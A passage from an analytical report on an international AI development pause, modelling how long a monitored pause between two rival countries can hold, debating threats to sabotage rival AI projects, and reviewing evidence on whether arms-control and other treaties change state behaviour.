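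Companies keep installing chips during the pause to serve their customers. In the model, compute doubles every six months, and four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. Each year of the pause therefore doubles how fast research could go. A secret programme that starts later begins from the same frozen AI model but with more compute, so it takes less time to catch up.

| Month in which the follower breaks out | Months until it catches up | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
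|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The payoff from racing is 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The window for responding to a secret advance falls below the critical 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that the pause cannot hold on these terms. Plan A's pause would still have more than three years left.

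The leader's model would still be as far ahead then as on the first day of the pause, so governments that compared only their models would miss the danger. A fixed deadline for detection would also go out of date. Inspectors who take ten months to find a breakout would be quick enough at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower would overtake the leader before they found it.

Gan arrived at 18.9 months by assuming that the leader loses its position once the follower passes its frozen model. But if the leader waited out all 36 months and then restarted, it would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6, because the follower would no longer benefit from diffusion after overtaking and its own research is slow. The result therefore applies to a contest in which a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for an attack or for coercion.

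The model also covers only a single review, with payoffs that stay the same from one date to the next, so it doesn't show what happens if the countries renew the pause repeatedly. Repeated renewals could help by lengthening the shadow of the future. Even when monitoring is good enough, mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

### What moves the limit

Gan changed the assumptions one at a time.

| Change | Last month in which the pause can hold |
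|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower gets 41% of its initial progress from diffusion, not 81% | 2.5 |

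Cheaper monitoring helps most. If monitoring costs half as much, the critical window is only about 3.4 months. By month 31.8, so little of the pause remains that it would end before a breakout could succeed, and the model no longer applies. This is a strong argument for funding verification research before a pause begins.

Matched safety research changes the payoffs. In the simulations, it lowers the chance of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third. Applying that reduction to the 10% risk in the payoff table raises CC from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. The critical window falls to 5.4 months. Inspectors would also have to check the safety programme, but the pause would still last longer if this raised the cost of monitoring by less than 27%.

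The last row of the table matters most for the United States and China. A follower that relies on its own research does not slow down as it approaches the leader. If it also had as much compute as the leader, it would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. An agreement could then start only if monitoring became much cheaper. The 81% follows from the model's other assumptions, and nobody has measured how much of China's progress depends on American research.

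When two countries are exactly level, any secret advance immediately puts the one that cheats ahead, so how long a pause can hold depends on how large a lead would decide the contest. If that lead is equal to 12 months of full-speed progress, the pause can hold until month 12.4, but if six months would be enough, the pause cannot hold at all.

### A cap on compute

The window shrinks because compute grows. If the two countries also froze their stocks of chips, a breakout in month 24 would take as long as one on the first day, and the original monitoring would still deter it. A slower buildup would also help, since halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3 and makes the window shrink more slowly.

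Aarne and Petrie gave another reason to worry about spare compute. In their model, cooperation is worth 1, winning a race 1.5 and losing 0, and a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. A state then gains by breaking out only if its chance of winning is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74%. Fast detection should keep that chance nearer to 50%. But an agreement that only monitors chips leaves both sides with large stocks that they could turn to forbidden work overnight, so its collapse could start a very fast race.

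A cap would also limit civilian uses of AI. In Gan's payoffs, each country loses 0.2 by pausing. If the limits on civilian uses raised that loss to more than about 0.44, cooperation would be worth so little that even a constant 12-month window would be too short. Negotiators could reduce the loss by exempting hardware that is poorly suited to training.

A cap on chips would also require limits on research into training methods. If training kept getting more efficient at the rate assumed in earlier sections, the time to respond would shrink almost as fast as if companies were still installing new chips.

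### When nobody believes the threat to race

All this assumes that the leader would restart its programme after catching the follower. It would do so only if racing is better for it than waiting while the follower advances, so DD must be higher than CD. In the example, DD is 1.0 and CD is 0.6.

If a race instead has a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe and nothing else changes, DD falls to 0.4, below CD, and the game becomes Chicken. A leader that caught the follower cheating would then do better to stay paused. The follower knows this and can break out openly. With these numbers, the leader's threat to race is not believable once the risk from a race passes about 53%.

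Greater fear of catastrophe made restraint easier in the model by Roussel and colleagues, but here it can make restraint harder, because the country that breaks out is counting on its rival's caution. A lone breakout still carries a risk of only 20% in this example, so the follower has much less to fear from running its programme alone than from a race.

The payoff table uses milder risks than Gan's simulations, in which an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time and a completed 36-month pause does so 2.3% of the time. At the simulations' risks, the threat to restart is not credible at first, so no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The pause can then hold until month 10.4. During the first six months, the governments would need some other way to respond.

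A lower risk would not solve the problem. If development at full speed had a 25% chance of catastrophe, the threat to race would be credible from the start, but avoiding a race would be worth much less. The pause could then hold for only 0.1 months, or until month 5.3 if monitoring cost half as much.

These simulated risks also depend on the assumption that the first country to finish developing advanced AI somehow ends the danger from the other country's programme. Without that assumption, the simulated chance of catastrophe with a 24-month mutual pause rises from 7% to 79%.

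### Threatening to sabotage the rival's project

A government could also respond to a breakout by stopping it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that powerful states would sabotage a rival's project if it seemed likely to give the rival control of a superintelligence. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. The attacks would probably begin with covert interference in training runs and could escalate to missile strikes on data centres.

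Sabotage partly avoids the credibility problem, since a government that fears a race does not have to join one, but it also increases the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that the danger comes from building superintelligence, which rivals would try to stop in any case. They wanted governments to make the process more orderly by agreeing on the steps of escalation, discussing what would provoke an attack, and accepting verification.

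Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimated how likely this is if the United States is the country ahead. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thought it 60% likely that China would use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and 60% likely that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, but they show that the argument depends on several uncertain steps.

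Critics disagree most about where to draw the line. Wildeford pointed out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. Hendrycks suggested acting when thousands of AI systems are doing AI research without human help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is the latest point at which a government could react. Companies could also approach the line in steps so small that no single one would justify an attack.

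Hendrycks and Khoja answered that most projections give months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They also argued that threats can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has brought the grid down. An imprecise threat may be enough to discourage a government from coming close to the line, but it gives little guidance to a government deciding whether to bomb a data centre.

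Sabotage may also achieve too little. If someone corrupts a training run, the developers can go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both carried on more slowly. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) adds that a country that stops voluntarily loses its programme just as surely as one whose rival destroys it. A country threatened with sabotage might therefore decide to continue and risk the attack.

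Delay still has some value. If a government could set a breakout back by three months, the extra time to respond would make up for about a year of compute growth in the pause model. Hendrycks and Khoja also noted that a country would have to spend heavily to protect its project from attack, which would leave it less for research and alert its rivals.

Governments could attack by mistake, too. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China buying large numbers of chips for a national cloud service, which Washington mistakes for a bid for superintelligence. Governments could also miss a real advance. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a strong model that had needed relatively little compute. If each side thinks the other may be about to attack, both have a reason to attack first.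 Hendrycks and Khoja said that any race would have these problems. They are right about the poor information, but a false alarm is more dangerous when the planned response is to attack than when it is to end a pause.

The two responses also call for different levels of security. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), mutual sabotage is stable only if each side can see the other's projects and damage them. For this reason, Delaney's list of policies that would suit supporters of mutual sabotage includes stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity. But weak security helps a follower copy the leader's work. In the pause model, halving diffusion lengthens the follower's initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. A government that wants time to respond should therefore protect its models, even though this makes its data centres harder to sabotage.

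Sabotage could instead serve as the penalty in an agreement. MIRI proposes moving the threshold for sabotage back to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which other governments can monitor. This would give them more time before a breakout succeeded, but would mean giving up some benefits of AI. The threat would then be close to an enforced limit on compute. Hendrycks and Khoja thought rivals were unlikely to accept a halt unless they could detect violations and stop them.

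### Making a breakout less decisive

Researchers at RAND have suggested relying less on attacks. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposed combining mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also wanted to discourage conflict by making the systems AI depends on more resilient. They drew on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

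It is uncertain how much protection is possible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that some analysts expect AI to expose submarines and mobile missiles to attack, while Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence.

If countries could withstand a rival's temporary lead, a breakout would need to produce a larger lead to be decisive. In Gan's model, when a lead of 9 months of full-speed progress is decisive, a pause between two equal countries can hold until month 5.7. If the decisive lead were 12 months, the pause could hold until month 12.4, and at 18 months, until month 22.8.

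## Whether treaties change what states do

Governments have signed a great many treaties and kept most of them. It is hard to tell from this record whether treaties change what governments do, because a government that keeps a treaty might have behaved the same way without it.

### High compliance and shallow treaties

In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that governments generally intend to keep their treaties. They presented this as an assumption rather than a finding, because they thought nobody could measure the overall level of compliance. They considered it more useful than the opposite assumption, that states cheat whenever it suits them.

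Chayes and Chayes argued that states usually break rules because the wording is ambiguous, they lack the means to carry out their promises, or economic and social conditions have changed since they signed. Few violations are calculated attempts to gain by cheating. Chayes and Chayes therefore favored settling disputes, helping weaker governments and making every state's conduct more visible. They distrusted sanctions, partly because only major powers can impose them alone.

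Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but doubted that this made enforcement unimportant. They gave the example of a school district that cuts its orchestras' rehearsals. If the orchestras switch to easier music, they may play as few wrong notes as those in a district that made no cuts, and a school board member who counts wrong notes could mistakenly conclude that rehearsals are a waste of money. Governments likewise choose what to commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break, so compliance may be high because treaties require little that is difficult.

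A treaty's depth is the equivalent of musical difficulty. Downs and colleagues defined it as how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can directly observe what states would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggested estimating it from the situation when states signed, or from the trend before then.

Deeper agreements are harder to sustain because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. Suppose two states each cut their arms, and each gains ten times the size of its rival's cut but loses the square of its own.

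| Cut by each state | CC | DC | DD | Lowest δ at which restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 21 | 30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 25 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 |

A cut of 5 is best for the two states together, but it requires five times as much patience as a cut of 1. In a similar model by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. If they agree to lower them by 5%, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to deter cheating, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37%.

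They found that most post-war arms control had been shallow. SALT I froze American land-based missile launchers at their existing number and let the Soviet Union finish those it was building. SALT II would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. The INF Treaty and START I made real cuts, but the Soviet political system was changing so much that old trends were a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaties. They counted the Montreal Protocol as shallow too.

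Trade was their main example of enforcement getting stronger as agreements deepen. Under GATT, either party to a dispute could block a ruling. Governments removed that veto in the same negotiations that created the WTO and lowered many trade barriers. This is suggestive, but governments that wanted freer trade may simply have wanted stronger rules as well.

Downs and colleagues also looked for deliberate cheating and found a lot of it under the Washington Naval Treaty. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser were each 20% heavier than announced. According to a historian they cited, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, which suggests that the treaty's lack of inspections was more harmful than the British Admiralty had supposed.

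Two of their other examples are weaker. They listed the Japanese battleship *Yamato*, which was almost twice its announced weight, but Japan began building it in 1937, after leaving the treaty system. They also listed two American aircraft carriers about 3,000 tons over the limit. American officials justified the extra weight with a clause about protecting ships against aircraft and submarines, so this case looks more like the ambiguity Chayes and Chayes had in mind.

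Ambiguity and incapacity do not explain every breach, however. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which limits air pollution in Europe, is clearly worded. Its parties did not disagree about what it required, and they had enough time to comply. Yet countries with greater political capacity complied no better than the others.

### One promise, studied four times

To find out whether a treaty changes behaviour, researchers need to compare governments that signed it with similar ones that did not. They have done this most thoroughly for Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that have trouble paying their foreign bills. A government that accepts Article VIII promises to let people obtain foreign currency for imports, interest and other current payments.

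Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, studied governments' promise to the IMF not to restrict payments for trade and other current transactions. She chose this promise because few other influences obscure its effect on what governments do. Governments decide for themselves whether to make it, and they cannot formally withdraw it. The IMF offers no direct reward for making it and rarely punishes a breach.

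The data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Governments that had accepted Article VIII restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for the others. After controlling for economic conditions and other measurable differences, Simmons estimated that accepting Article VIII made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely. She attributed the effect to reputation, since investors and traders can take their business elsewhere if a government breaks its promise.

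von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compared this kind of study to a drug trial in which the patients decide who takes the drug. The IMF usually encouraged governments to accept Article VIII only after they had removed most of their restrictions. Among governments that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% in about the last four years before signing. Some may have come to believe in open markets, and then both lifted their restrictions and signed. If so, a researcher who cannot measure that belief will credit the treaty with its effects.

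Von Stein addressed this problem with a statistical model that jointly estimates which governments sign and how signatories and non-signatories behave, allowing unmeasured causes to affect both. In this model, signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a government lifted them, and had almost no effect after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII works mostly as a screen, because governments without serious intentions will not make the effort needed to sign.

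Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A government that plans to sign has reason to change its behaviour beforehand, so the treaty may cause some of the improvement that comes before signing. They also found a technical fault in von Stein's model and traced much of the disagreement to other choices, such as how each model dealt with the passage of time.

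They then matched governments that signed with similar ones that did not, and found good matches for between 42 and 47 of the 66 signatories. Signing lowered the chance of restrictions in the following year by about 24 percentage points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 4 to 43 points. Matching also works only if researchers have measured everything important.

Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues tested this weakness in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science* (2018), using simulated data with a hidden cause. Matching estimates of the true effect were off by at least 41%, while estimates from their own, more flexible model were off by at most 7%. They then applied that model to Article VIII.

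| Estimate | Fall in the chance of restrictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 50 |
| Simmons | Up to 27 |
| von Stein | 13 in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | 24 in the year after signing |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | 6 for signatories; 10 to 11 for the others, had they signed |

The last estimate is probably the best of the four, because it allows for hidden causes without depending so heavily on one set of statistical assumptions. It suggests that both sides were partly right. The promise required less change from the governments that signed than from those that did not, but it still influenced the signers for about ten years.

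The effect on signatories is only about an eighth of the difference in the simple comparison. An agreement on AI would similarly attract governments that already wanted restraint, so restraint among its members would be weak evidence that the agreement had caused it.

### The review of 2022

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a much broader review, "International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects," in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

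The work took ten years. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact. In Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, one of the researchers said that only about 82 of those studies reported their results in enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

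Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* finds that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on subjects such as the environment, human rights and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only feature under negotiators' control that seemed likely to make these treaties work better, so the paper recommends them to policymakers.

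This supports Downs and colleagues on enforcement. Successful treaties also seemed to work more by changing what governments regarded as normal than through slow legal processes, which gives some support to Chayes and Chayes.

The title overstates the evidence. Governments have made more than 250,000 treaties, and the analysis covers 53 that somebody had studied with statistics. Such studies need many countries, some that joined the treaty and some that did not. SALT I, a missile treaty between two superpowers, has no comparison group, so this method cannot show whether it worked. Human rights treaties also differ from agreements between rivals. A government that tortures its own citizens does not directly endanger the other parties, so they have less reason to retaliate.

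The finding about enforcement has its own selection problem, because governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep. The review gives reason not to assume that a signed treaty will work, but negotiators cannot use it to estimate how much a particular penalty would help.

### Nuclear inspectors

Researchers studying agreements between military rivals have to rely mainly on individual cases. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is usually the first success they cite. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do, and nearly every other country has joined the treaty.

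The states that joined were already less likely to seek nuclear weapons, which explains part of this record. India, Pakistan and Israel wanted to keep the nuclear option and never joined. Most members had never tried to build a bomb, and several of those most able to build one had American protection. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for such differences in a 2016 study, and still concluded that joining made a state less likely to seek nuclear weapons. So the treaty probably helped, though by less than the number of members would suggest.

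The IAEA's inspectors have had mixed results. Until 1991 they mostly checked the materials and sites that governments declared. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspections, yet it ran a secret bomb programme, partly at a nuclear complex that inspectors visited regularly. They discovered its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In 1997 the agency introduced the Additional Protocol, which each government can choose whether to accept. It gives inspectors access to more places and lets them look for traces of undeclared work.

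With North Korea, detection worked much better than enforcement. In 1992 inspectors found that the country had probably produced more plutonium than it admitted. The following year it refused them access to two suspicious sites. A deal with the United States froze its known plutonium production from 1994 to 2002, but North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had 14 years of warning but could not agree on a way to stop it.

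However, North Korea's departure did not lead other states to rush for nuclear weapons. In *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, Egel and Vaynman (2021) used this case to argue that an agreement can survive one state's violation. They made the same point about Syria, whose use of chemical weapons did not lead many other states to use them.

They also thought agreements last longer if the parties can punish a violation without leaving. The 2015 deal with Iran had such a procedure, known as snapback, for restoring UN sanctions. European governments used it in 2025, after the United States had left the deal and Israeli and American aircraft had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran responded to the bombing by suspending cooperation with the inspectors. A government that attacks a suspected violator may therefore lose its best source of information about what the violator does next, which matters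 for proposals to enforce an AI agreement by sabotage.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Biological Weapons Convention required little change from the United States, because President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. Compliance would have required much more from the Soviet Union, but soon after signing, Soviet leaders expanded their programme and hid much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme.

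In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials were suspicious but could not prove what had happened. The clearest evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

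Inspectors might not have prevented this, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons, and a laboratory can destroy its stocks before visitors arrive. Governments left inspections out of the treaty partly because they would have been difficult and intrusive. Negotiators later spent years on a plan to add them, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American secrets.

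A ban on AI research would have much the same weakness, because small teams could hide some of the work. Pasechnik's defection supports the case for protecting whistleblowers, although it came about 15 years after Biopreparat was created.

### The end of New START

The United States and the Soviet Union kept negotiating despite serious disputes about cheating. Moscow violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. Egel and Vaynman point out that neither this violation nor Soviet violations of SALT II ended those agreements. The two countries signed the INF Treaty in 1987, two years before they settled the radar dispute.

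New START, the last treaty to limit US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. When it took effect in 2011, Russia was already slightly below the warhead limit, so the limit did not at first require Russia to make cuts. But the inspections gave each side information about the other's forces that it could not easily get in other ways.

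The United States and Russia stopped inspections under the New START nuclear arms treaty in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them during the war in Ukraine. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would stay within the treaty's numerical limits. The treaty permitted only one extension, which the two countries had already used.

The New START treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement ready (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). President Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump called instead for a new, more modern treaty. Russia's foreign minister then said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

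Informal restraint of this kind can outlast a treaty, but each side has to rely on satellites and spies to judge whether the other is still holding back. Neither country can easily count the warheads on each of the other's missiles this way, and both can add warheads to missiles they already have.

What the two countries do after the treaty ends will not show exactly how much it restrained them. If both stay within the old limits, the treaty may never have required much of them. If they build more, China's growing arsenal may be as important a reason as the treaty's expiry. For an AI pause with an end date, negotiators would need to begin work on the next agreement while the two governments were still cooperating, because they may no longer be cooperating when the first one expires.

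### What these cases can teach about AI

In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues examined agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls to draw lessons for AI. They emphasised verification, enforcement, incentives to join and the ability to adapt to new technology.

The cases are good evidence for adaptation, since the IAEA changed its methods after its failure in Iraq, but they are weaker evidence for verification than they seem. Nuclear agreements with inspectors have done better than the biological convention, which has none, but nuclear material is also much easier to track than bacteria. States tend to accept inspections where inspections are likely to work, so the comparison exaggerates what inspectors would achieve elsewhere. North Korea also shows that finding a violation does not necessarily end it.

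Mauricio Baker concluded in a 2023 study of nuclear verification that, with suitable preparation, the problems of checking large-scale AI development could be made no worse than those that states had managed in nuclear arms control. Baker recommended setting up an incomplete verification system early, so that governments could close its gaps quickly if they later wanted a stricter agreement.

History supports the advice about preparation. Egel and Vaynman describe how American and Soviet scientists tested monitoring equipment together, which changed both governments' views of how well they could detect nuclear tests. The comparison with nuclear arms control is weaker. The IAEA had time to learn from Iraq because inspectors uncovered the programme before Iraq had built a bomb, but an AI agreement with an incomplete verification system might not survive its first large failure.

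Fujimoto and Benz defend nuclear arms control as the main model for military AI, because it has the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on checks. They acknowledge important differences. Private companies lead AI development, and the technology may change substantially during a single negotiation. Nuclear inspectors can use physical measurements that experts on both sides accept, but researchers have no comparable test for whether an AI system will behave dangerously. The lack of such a test is another reason to limit compute, even if compute is only a rough measure of danger.

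A few dozen treaties are too few to give reliable odds for any of this. Even if ten treaties with inspections had all succeeded, and their outcomes were independent, a true failure rate as high as 26% would produce that record about one time in 20. Real treaties are far from independent, since the same two countries made many of the best-documented ones, often with the same officials and under the same threat of nuclear war. The record also leaves out most of the agreements that rivals considered but never signed.

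Negotiators can use old treaties to find weaknesses in a new draft. The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A similar clause in an AI agreement would let a government prepare under the treaty's protection, then withdraw and race openly without breaking any rule. Negotiators could require much longer notice and keep inspectors in place throughout it, but a government determined to leave could still expel the inspectors.
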